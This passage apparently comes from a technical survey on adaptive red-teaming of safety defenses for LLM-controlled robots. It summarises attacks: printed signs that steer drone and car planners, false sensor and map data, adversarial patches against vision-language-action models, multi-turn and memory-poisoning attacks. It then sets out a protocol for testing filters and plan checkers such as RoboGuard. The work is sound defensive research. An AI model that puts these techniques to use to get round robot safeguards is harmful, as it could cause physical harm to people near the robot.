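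The tests used GPT-4o to choose landing sites for a drone, drive a car and identify a vehicle from the air. On photographs that the search hadn't used, the signs produced the attacker's chosen answer 71%, 82% and 91% of the time, respectively. In a flight simulator, a sign sent the drone to a cluttered roof in 92% of runs; without the sign, it always chose the clear roof. Another test used photographs of printed signs, taken by the camera of a small robot vehicle facing an obstacle. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 88–93% of cases, compared with 4% without a sign. These percentages are based on the model's answers to the photographs, not on collisions.

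The search made the signs much more effective. In the landing task, signs with wording from the collection in plain black-and-white lettering worked about a quarter of the time with GPT-4o, while fully optimized signs worked 73% of the time on the photographs used in the search. Testing with only a fixed set of plain signs would have made the drone's planner look much safer than it was.

Some robots convert printed text to characters before passing it to a language model. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) built a filter for such text and tested it with 19 reworded commands, 30 times each. Of the 570 attempts, 58 (10.2%) got through, and all of them came from two wordings, one of which worked 30 times out of 30 and the other 28. The filter forwarded suspicious text to a language model for a second check, but both wordings passed the initial keyword check and so never reached that model.

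### A false map

RoboGuard's constraints depend on the accuracy of the robot's map. If a person is standing in a corridor but the map doesn't show anyone there, RoboGuard might write no constraint about the corridor, and the robot's plan would pass even though the check worked as designed. In the adaptive tests by Ravichandran and colleagues, some versions of the attacker could read the map but none could change it, so the 5.2% success rate doesn't measure how well RoboGuard resists an attacker who can change the map.

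A sign can corrupt a robot's map as well as a single decision. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes a household robot that labels objects with an image classifier and stores the labels in a three-dimensional map. It reports several episodes in which a sticker with a misleading word led the robot to store the wrong label. The robot kept exploring for several seconds, then returned and picked up the wrong object, relying on the stored label without looking again. A defense that checks the camera image only at the moment of action could therefore miss the cause, because the robot stored the wrong label earlier.

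Dorzhiev also fed false readings from a laser range sensor to a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Software turned the readings into a text description of nearby obstacles and placed it in the planner's system prompt. The planner, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did what the attacker wanted in all 90 trials. The text filter checked only incoming instructions, so it never examined the sensor description.

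The three attacks behind the perfect score all invented obstacles, and the robot turned away or stopped, which would have been sensible if the obstacles had been real. Dorzhiev didn't test hiding a real obstacle, which would be more dangerous. Dorzhiev also points out that an attacker with this access to the robot's internal network could command the motors directly. But false readings are harder to detect, because a monitor that approves any movement the planner has requested would also approve the movements they cause, and the logs would appear to justify them.

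A robot's map can also become false through other robots. In one experiment in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), an attacker inserted false data into a shared map so that an ordinary object hid an object of interest. A defense based on how much the robots trusted one another restored the hidden object. Liu and colleagues found more work on defending a robot's model of the world than on attacking it, and no agreement on what such an attacker can do. This makes the defenses hard to compare. RoboGuard's behavior with a false map has not been measured.

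### Models that output motions directly

Vision-language-action models turn images and words directly into motor commands, so they often produce no plan for a plan checker to read. An instruction filter still works on harmful instructions, but many attacks on these models change the image instead of the instruction.

Many of these attacks use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that the attacker optimizes to mislead the model. One common method looks for the patch p that solves

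maximize over p: the average distance between a(p) and a,

where a is the correct action and a(p) is the action the model chooses with the patch in view. This makes the robot do something wrong without specifying what. A targeted attack instead searches for a patch that produces a chosen action. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark in a simulator, notes that researchers have barely explored targeted attacks that steer a robot through a long sequence of actions. Such an attack would be closer to a robot jailbreak than one that merely makes the arm miss.

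Attackers don't always need access to the victim's model. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) presents a single patch meant to work on models that the attacker has never accessed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) considers both an attacker who has the model's weights and one who can only submit images and instructions and observe the resulting actions. Attackers can also use text. In a 2025 study described by Samarakoon and colleagues, Jones and others adapted chatbot jailbreaks to these models and gained complete control over the robot's actions.

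In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for images that make a robot stop responding to instructions. The attack succeeded 76.2% of the time on average across three models and four benchmarks, and one image could work with many instructions. A frozen robot performs no forbidden actions, so a monitor that only looks for them would miss the failure, even if the robot has stopped with its arm in someone's way or has left a stove on. A rule that requires an action within a certain time could catch it.

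One defense detects patches by a side effect. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports that a patch can create features in the model's vision system that resemble a second, "phantom robot". The defense compares what the camera shows with the robot's internal measurements of where its parts are. To test it adaptively, an attacker would penalize robot-like features in the patch search. If the resulting patches still misdirected the arm, the defense would have detected a common trait of existing attacks and not the underlying weakness, as several image defenses did in 2017 and 2018.

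### Requests spread over several turns or tasks

Suppose someone asks a household robot to put away a power strip under a plant stand, and an hour later asks it to water the plant. Neither request sounds harmful, so a filter that judges one sentence at a time would probably pass both. A defense that looks at the scene might catch the second. *SafeMind* (2025) includes 750 pairs of images in which the same instruction is harmless in one scene and hazardous in the other. It tests whether a robot can recognize such hazards, but its scenes are ready-made, whereas an attacker who can make several requests can use the robot to arrange the scene.

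Most evidence on these attacks comes from chatbots and software agents. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) describes attackers who build up context over a conversation, try several branches of it, or divide the goal among separate sessions. An attack succeeds if any reply reaches a set level of harm within the allowed number of turns, so that number is part of the attack budget. With a robot, the tester would judge the state of the room after every turn, because the harm may come from the combination of actions.

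Separate sessions matter more when a system keeps memory between them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attempts to plant false entries in the long-term memory of two software agents succeeded about half the time on average. The agents later retrieved those entries without checking where they came from, and defenses against prompt injection gave incomplete protection. It is not yet known whether robot memories are equally vulnerable. Liu and colleagues list memory among the least studied entry points, though they warn that the number of papers on a topic measures research attention rather than risk.

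Unlike chatbots, robots also can't always undo a mistake. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes injected text that told a robot system to break an egg during other tasks. The same text succeeded half the time during one task and 90% of the time during a food-slicing task, because the second task took the robot past the egg. These rates are rough because each combination had only five runs. With another version of the attack, the robot always returned to its original task but could no longer finish it because of the damage. A tester who checked only whether the defense got the robot to resume its task would have counted those runs as recoveries.

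Fixed benchmarks can include some of these attacks. *$S^3$* (2026) introduces 675 tasks, some of which combine a harmless job and a hazardous one in a single request. One of its three ways of combining them is called "adaptive", but it only adds text that overrides the earlier instruction. It doesn't change in response to the defense, so it isn't adaptive in the sense used here. Mixed tasks are still useful for testing whether a defense can stop the hazardous job without abandoning the harmless one.

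### Deciding which routes to test

A robot's developer might reasonably object that many of these attacks don't apply. Someone has to enter the building to put up a sign, and an attacker who already controls the robot's internal network has easier ways to cause harm. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) adds that optimizing where text is placed is often impractical when a camera can view the scene from anywhere.

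The results from Burbano and colleagues partly support the last point. When they optimized a landing sign for a single photograph, it worked 84% of the time on that photograph but only 48% of the time on new ones. The latter rate rose to 71% for signs optimized for several photographs, and the simulated drone followed one of these signs while the drone was moving. So a changing viewpoint makes the attack harder, but didn't prevent it in that test.

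An attacker also doesn't always need to be near the robot, since a printed label can arrive on a parcel. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) considers software agents that write programs for a robot arm and also read files, emails and web pages. An attacker could try to reach such a robot from another country.

A clearly stated threat model settles these questions. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, for example, the attacker may place one patch in the camera's view but can't change the model, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. The attacker's knowledge is separate from the route of attack. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers with full, partial or no inside knowledge, and any of them might use a sign.

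The threat model also sets the limits of the true worst case W, the share of harmful goals that some permitted input can achieve. If A is the set of inputs allowed by a narrow threat model and B is a wider set that contains all of A, then

W(A) ≤ W(B),

because every input that works under the narrow model is still available under the wider one. An attack that succeeds with typed instructions alone therefore counts against the robot under the wider model too. A defense that survives typed instructions hasn't shown anything about signs.

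The table applies this to three invented robots.

| Robot | Harmful instructions | Signs, labels and patches | False map data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot that takes orders only from logged-in staff | Test if a dishonest employee or a stolen account is a concern | Test, because parcels bring in outside text | Test if other machines can write to the map |
| Shop robot that anyone can talk to | Test, including series of requests | Test | Test if stickers can change stored labels |
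| Street delivery robot that takes orders through an app | Test what a customer can enter | Test, because anyone on the route can show it a sign | Test if robots share a map |

A printed label may be the most likely attack on the warehouse robot, and the typed jailbreaks that fill existing benchmarks the least likely.

Developers should leave an attack route out of the test only if they can name and check a barrier that blocks it. Dorzhiev notes that authentication on the robot's internal network would block the false sensor messages, but default installations of the common robot software ROS 2 don't switch it on. A developer who has switched it on can leave out that attack and test the authentication instead. The test should still include stickers that make the robot mislabel an object, because authentication wouldn't block false information from the robot's own camera.

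The threat model should also specify whether an attacker can combine routes. A customer who can speak to the shop robot and put up a sign could use the sign to supply the part of a request that the instruction filter would have blocked. The robot could pass separate tests of each route and still be vulnerable to this combined attack.

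## What an adaptive evaluation of a robot defense requires

Much of the method for an adaptive evaluation comes from the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues. They wrote it for image classifiers, so some steps need changing for a machine that moves. A protocol for robots could run in this order:

1. Fix the harmful goals, the threat model and the highest acceptable false positive rate.
2. Attack the whole defended system, from the input to the robot's movements.
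3. Design at least one attack for each part of the defense.
4. Use several different search methods, and skilled people as well.
5. Raise the attack budget until success levels off.
6. Confirm a sample of the results on a physical robot under safe conditions.
7. Save the successful attacks as a fixed set for testing later versions.

### Decisions to make before the first attack

Testers should write each harmful goal as a condition they can check. They can detect a broken vase from the final state of the room, but secret filming may leave the room looking normal, so they also need a record of the whole run. Some goals should fall outside the defense's written rules, because otherwise the test can't reveal a missing rule. Liu and colleagues recommend running every kind of attack on the same set of tasks, all of which the robot can complete when nobody is attacking it.

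The threat model determines what the testers receive. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a red team, a group of people who attack a system to test it, with at least the access, information and resources that real attackers would have. If a company plans to publish a description of its plan checker when the robot goes on sale, the red team needs that description during the test.

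Real attackers may put in much more effort than a red team. To compensate, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving the red team full knowledge of the defenses or loosening the defenses' thresholds. On a robot, testers could let the instruction filter pass riskier requests than usual. If attacks succeed only at the looser setting, the developer learns roughly how much safety margin the normal setting leaves.

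A robot developer has to set the false positive limit first because blocking more requests can lower almost any attack success rate. For defenses that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest a curve showing how much ordinary performance the system loses at each threshold. The developer could choose a point on that curve, such as blocking at most 2% of safe instructions, and freeze the settings before the attacks begin. Checking the limit requires a fairly long list of safe instructions. If a filter blocks 6 out of 300, the measured rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

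### Attacking the whole system and each of its parts

Carlini and colleagues tell developers to ask what attack could defeat their defense, and then to try it. A robot with several defenses needs an attack for each. The tester might reword a request to get past the instruction filter, look for harmful plans that the plan checker's rules don't cover, and split a dangerous action into steps that the action monitor judges one at a time. If the threat model includes signs or false map data, the tester also needs to try attacks that use each of them.

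These attacks are easier to develop with the other defenses switched off, because the tester can then see which part stopped an attempt. The final result must still come from testing the complete system. If three defenses each stop 90% of attacks, one attack in a thousand gets past all three when their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same attacks. Liu and colleagues warn that a planner and a supposedly independent judge can share weaknesses when they use the same type of model, similar prompts or the same corrupted map.

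The complete system also includes software that people don't usually think of as a defense, such as the speech recognizer and the code that sends a rejected plan back for another attempt. An attack counts as a success even if it causes harm only on the planner's third attempt.

### Search methods and people

Running many similar attacks adds little. Carlini and colleagues cite two image attacks that differ only in their starting point, and say testers learn more by replacing one of them with a different approach. Testing three versions of RoboPAIR with slightly different instructions would probably be just as redundant. A better mix for a robot might include a language model that rewrites prompts, a program that runs every short plan through the plan checker, and a gradient attack if the attacker could have the planner's weights. Random search is a useful check, because if it finds a failure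 that the other methods missed, those methods need improvement.

In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people succeeded in scenarios where the automated search had failed. The organizers offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, so participants had a reason to keep going after the first success. The comparison with the search isn't entirely fair, since up to several hundred people worked on a scenario while the search had one run. Nasr and colleagues say that giving every person the same number of attempts would have made the comparison more reliable.

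*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes filters for chatbots, asked participants to find one strategy that worked on all eight of its harmful questions. Robot testers should count each goal separately, because someone who wants to block a fire exit doesn't need a method that also works for spying. But the paper has a scoring rule worth copying, which counted an answer as a jailbreak only if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's answer. Robot testers could likewise compare the harm done by the defended robot with the harm done by the undefended one, so that nudging a shelf doesn't count the same as knocking it over.

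Google DeepMind's document recommends keeping the red team separate from the defense's developers, who may share the same blind spots. Nasr and colleagues point out that developers are often in the best position to find weaknesses in their own work. An evaluation can follow both pieces of advice by having developers attack the defense first and fix what they find, then having an outside team test the frozen version.

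Testers also need to check the scoring. In one automated attack by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but revealed nothing useful about the defense. A search in a simulator could similarly exploit a bug, such as a glass that breaks whenever the gripper touches it. Testers should watch recordings of the claimed successes and a sample of the failures.

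### When the budget is large enough

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps in an attack. If the success rate rises, the attack was still improving and needed more steps. They add that few realistic threat models would allow an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000. This is less obvious for a robot if every step requires a physical trial, since 1,000 trials of two minutes each take about 33 hours. However, an attacker with a copy of the defense can run most of the steps on a computer.

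The search by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 permitted queries. This doesn't show that attackers in general had reached their limit, because the search ran only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to do better. A tester should therefore keep doubling both the number of fresh starts and the length of each search until neither increase achieves any new attack goals.

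*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of software agents, limits the attacker to a set number of strategies and turns per strategy, then reports the probability of a first success within those limits. For a robot, the limits should cover queries, robot time and hours of human work. The most useful result is a curve of S(B), the share of goals achieved within budget B. The published RoboGuard results cover only one budget, five rounds per attack, so they don't show whether the 5.2% attack success rate would rise with more rounds.

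### Checks for a weak attack

An attack can fail because it is broken, even without a defense. The simplest way to check is to remove the defense and run the attack again. Carlini and colleagues recommend keeping every component that was added for reasons other than defense. On a robot, this means turning off blocking while keeping the same planner, function list and error handling. If the attack still fails, the cause may be a formatting problem or a planner that can't do the task. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o planner led to harm only 48% of the time, so the other 52% shouldn't be counted as attacks a defense stopped.

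Defenses that rely on randomness need another version of this check. The tester fixes the random choices and confirms that the attack succeeds, then turns the randomness back on and measures how much the success rate falls.

A stricter check is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) built such a test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each test picture, they kept most of the network unchanged but replaced its last layer with one trained so that at least one permitted change to the picture would definitely alter the label. Then they ran the original attack on the modified network. If it missed the planted weakness, its failure against the real defense was little evidence that the defense worked.

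The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the other two. When an attack fails the test, the evaluation gives no reason to trust the defense, but the failure doesn't prove that the defense is weak.

For a plan checker like RoboGuard, a tester could secretly delete the constraint that protects one of twenty regions and see whether the attack finds a harmful plan through that region. For an instruction filter, the tester could add a narrow exception that lets certain wordings through. The gap must be possible to find, but not too easily. Zimmermann and colleagues measured the difficulty by making about as many random guesses as the attack had tries. If random guesses find the gap just as often, the attack's success is little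 evidence that it searches well.

An attack might pass this test while ignoring the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues added an inverted test for defenses with a detector, in which the attack must find an input that the detector flags. On a robot, the tester would reverse the instruction filter so that it passes only what it would normally block. An attack that uses the filter's responses should adapt to both versions.

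Finally, an attack should do no worse with more access or a larger budget. An attacker who can see a plan checker's constraints can always ignore them, so a lower success rate suggests that the attacking model used the extra information poorly. Testers should make this comparison goal by goal, because the average success rate can rise even when the attack fails at some goals it achieved before.

RoboGuard's evaluation passes two of these checks. RoboPAIR's prompts usually worked without the defense, and the adaptive attack's average success rose as Ravichandran and colleagues gave it more access. They didn't report tests with a planted gap or a larger budget. With accept-or-reject feedback, the adaptive attack did barely better than replayed prompts. This could mean that RoboGuard is strong or that five rounds of RoboPAIR can't use such limited feedback. A test with a planted gap would help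 distinguish these explanations.

Results from human attackers can fail these checks for harmless reasons. On one challenge in the contest, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 23.8% succeeded when the PromptGuard filter protected it. Participants chose which challenges to attempt and how hard to try, so the two percentages reflect different mixtures of people and effort, and the filter probably didn't help the attackers. The share of goals that at least one participant achieved is a more reliable measure than the share of submissions that worked.

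### What a physical robot adds

Physical trials are slow. An 800-query search on each of 300 goals requires up to 240,000 attempts. At two minutes per attempt, one robot running day and night would need 333 days. Fifty copies of a simulator working at the same speed would need about a week. If a text-only attempt takes ten seconds, fifty parallel copies could finish in about 13 hours.

After each trial, someone must put the room back as it was. A cup left ten centimeters out of place could cause the next attempt to fail, and the tester might credit the defense. The robot's map and memory, and any memory in the defense, need resetting too. But if an attack spreads a harmful goal over several tasks, the tester should reset only between complete sequences.

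A single success is hard to interpret because sensor noise, the planner's sampling and small differences in grip can all change the outcome from one run to the next. If a search tries 1,000 prompts that each work 0.5% of the time, it will find about five successes even though no prompt is better than the rest. The tester should rerun each successful prompt, perhaps ten times, and report how often it works again. The original success still matters, since a person would have been hurt that time.

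Simulator errors can make an attack look more or less dangerous than it would be on a real robot. Liu and colleagues note that simulators often idealize vision, motion, communication delays and emergency stops. A simulated robot might tip over a shelf that a real one couldn't move, or the simulator might treat the shelf as fixed when a real robot could knock it over.

Some harm also appears only during execution. In the trial where RoboGuard let the robot explore with an empty map, a tester who examined only the first plan would not have seen anything harmful or seen the defense intervene.

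### Text, simulator, robot

Liu and colleagues propose three levels of evaluation: standard simulators, then tests that put the attack through real sensors, then a complete physical robot. For defenses that use language models, it makes sense to start with a text stage, which takes fewer resources, and to use the sensor tests for attacks that involve signs or patches.

| Stage | What runs | What it can miss |
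|---|---|---|
| Text | The defense and planner, with written maps or stored images | Failed actions, changes to the map during a task, and harm that depends on timing or force |
| Simulator | The complete robot software in a simulated room | Effects the simulator doesn't model, realistic camera noise and delays |
| Robot | The physical robot in a protected test area | Rare failures, harm too dangerous to stage, and behavior at full speed |

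Testers should report success separately at each stage of an attack. Liu and colleagues distinguish the share of attacks that produce a harmful plan from the share that cause the harmful outcome. If 40% of attacks produce a harmful plan and 10% cause the harm, only a quarter of the harmful plans led to harm. The defense may have stopped the rest, or the robot may have been unable to carry them out. In the second case, the same attacks would be more dangerous with a more capable planner.

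A random sample of failed attacks should move from each stage to the next along with the successful ones, because a prompt that looks harmless in text may cause harm when someone is standing in the robot's path. Choosing attacks at random for the robot tests also lets testers estimate how well the simulator predicts reality. If 18 of 30 randomly chosen simulator successes also work on the robot, the true share among all simulator successes is probably between 41% and 77%. Testers who ran only the 30 most impressive attacks would learn little about how often the others work.

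For dangerous physical trials, Liu and colleagues recommend safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. These precautions can make a defense look better than it is. If an action monitor takes half a second to respond, a robot moving at 0.25 meters per second travels 12.5 centimeters before it starts braking, while one moving at 1 meter per second travels 50 centimeters. Testers should measure the delay and calculate what would have happened at normal speed. If the operator presses the emergency stop, they should record that separately and not credit the defense.

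Every successful attack can then go into a fixed set for checking later versions. Yeke and colleagues built their benchmark so that testers can save prompts and images for reuse. In a physical test, a prompt may work only with a certain map, object layout or memory, so the saved case should include these and the software versions. The set should also include similar safe tasks, so that a developer can't fix an old failure by blocking everything like it.

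### What no successes in 35 trials means

In the physical RoboGuard trials, replayed RoboPAIR prompts failed all 35 times. If the trials were independent and each had the same probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)³⁵. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 8.2%.

Even under favorable assumptions, the result is compatible with an attack that works about once in twelve attempts. To bring the upper bound on the attack's success rate below 1%, testers would need 299 independent trials without a success. At two minutes each, these would take about ten hours of robot time, not counting resets.

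The 8% applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, from a search against the undefended planner. It is not an upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who searches against the defended one. If one prompt in 10,000 always defeats the defense, a tester who draws 35 prompts at random has a 99.7% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

The trials also weren't independent, because they used five rephrasings of each of seven behaviors. RoboGuard never reads the request, so if it correctly forbids driving at a person, it will probably stop all five versions of the collision request. If rephrasings of the same behavior always had the same result, the 35 trials would provide only seven independent observations, and the upper bound would rise to 35%. Even that figure assumes the seven behaviors were a random sample of possible harms, but researchers chose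 them by hand.

### What 5.2% means for a persistent attacker

In simulation, the attack with full access to RoboGuard succeeded 5.2% of the time. If an attacker can repeat the attack and each run has an independent 5.2% chance, the probability of at least one success in 20 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.052)²⁰ ≈ 66%.

But a 5.2% average can come from very different patterns, and repetition helps the attacker much more in some than in others.

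| Pattern behind the 5.2% average | Average chance of success within 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Every goal has a 5.2% chance on each run | 66% |
| One of the seven goals has a 36% chance, and the others have none | 14% |
| The attack always works in 5.2% of the combinations of goal and map, and never in the rest | 5% |

In the second pattern, an attacker who wants that one goal is almost certain to achieve it within 20 runs, while an attacker who wants any of the other six never succeeds. The third pattern is plausible for a checker that generates nearly the same constraints when given the same map, because a plan that fails once will usually fail again. Rephrasing the request doesn't remove this dependence between runs, since every version leads to the same goal and constraints.

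Dependence between runs can also help the attacker. The 66% figure is based on the assumption that runs are independent, but a person or a language model can learn from the first ten failures and do better in the next ten. To show which pattern applies, testers can run the complete attack 20 times on each combination of goal and map and publish the results for each.

### Cost, comparison, publication and stopping

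The full protocol takes far more work than replaying a list, but the early stages are often enough. If a few hours of text attacks produce harmful plans that also work in the simulator, the developer has something to fix and doesn't need a physical robot yet. The later stages are mainly for defenses that withstand the early ones. Working around poor documentation can also take longer than the attacks. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who tested the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. Developers can spare others most of that work by releasing the code, the settings and a single command that runs the whole defended robot in simulation.

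Adaptive results are also hard to compare, since each defense faces a different attack. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini objects to claims that one defense is some number of percentage points better than another. He compares them to claiming that one type of neural network is better than another because it scored 99% on handwritten digits while the other scored 95% on color photographs. Nasr and colleagues say that their own figures aren't necessarily comparable across defenses.

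Testers can compare defenses more fairly by using the same goals, robot, false positive limit and budget for each one, then trying every attack that succeeds against one defense on the others. For each defense and goal, they record the attacker's best result. The ranking may still be unfair, because the team attacking one defense may have been more skilled or luckier than the rest. An adaptive test is better for finding out whether a defense deserves trust, but small differences between versions of the same defense are easier to measure with a fixed prompt set.

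Publishing a working attack on a robot could help someone hurt people. Nasr and colleagues considered the same risk for language models and decided that withholding their methods would be more dangerous, because developers would keep deploying defenses that only appear to work. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses before submitting their paper. The developers of all but one acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the researchers released their code.

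Full release is harder to justify for robots already in people's homes, particularly if the manufacturer can't update them quickly. A reasonable compromise is to warn the manufacturer, publish the method and success rates, and give the working prompts only to other testers until the robots are fixed. Withholding the prompts makes the results harder to check, so at least one independent team should receive everything.

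Adaptive testing has no natural end, since a better attack may always exist. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation that finds no successful attack has only failed to prove that the defense is broken. Testers can still set a stopping rule in advance, such as stopping when two successive doublings of the budget and a new search method produce no new successes. They can then report how much effort the defense withstood, for instance that three skilled people with full documentation achieved none of 50 goals in 200 hours. A company can weigh that against who might attack its robot and what they could gain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses red-team results in this way, as a cautious estimate of what novices could do. The estimate would be less cautious for a robot that attracts experts.

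### How results age

An attack that works on a particular version of a robot will keep working in the same conditions until someone changes the robot, but a failed attack shows only that the attackers of that time didn't find a way in. RoboGuard's adaptive results come from GPT-4o, a model first released in 2024. In tests on prompt injection, Kurakin and colleagues found that every target was less resistant to more capable attackers. Nobody has measured how much a newer attacker would raise RoboGuard's 5.2%.

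Measuring the effect of a newer attacking model would be fairly simple. The tester replaces only the attacking model, keeps the planner, defense and goals unchanged, and repeats the search with the same budget. Any clear increase in attack success comes from the new attacker. Replaying the old prompts can't reveal this effect, because the prompts don't improve when the attacking model does.

Updating the planner changes the system under test. A new planner may refuse more requests, but it may also be better at carrying out the harmful ones it accepts. Developers should therefore repeat the adaptive test after any major change to the planner, defense or map software, and when a much stronger attacking model becomes available. They should report each result with its date and the exact model versions, so that later readers can tell what has changed since the test.

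### A reporting checklist

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist blindly, because a useless defense could satisfy every item and some strong defenses don't. The same caution applies to this list of what a report on a robot defense should contain:

- The harmful goals, how testers judged success, and which goals the defense's rules don't mention.
- The threat model, including the attacker's routes, knowledge and access.
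- The date, and the versions and settings of the planner, defense, attacker and judge.
- The false positive rate and the share of safe tasks completed, at the same settings as the attacks.
- The attack success rate without the defense.
- The attacks designed for each part of the defense, and the feedback they received.
- Success for each goal, combining all attacks, as well as the average.
- Success at several budgets, including repeated searches, and the rule for stopping.
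- The results of the planted-gap test and the other checks for a weak attack.
- The number of trials in text, simulation and on the robot, how testers chose the physical sample, and how often successes repeated.
- What code, prompts and logs are available, and to whom.
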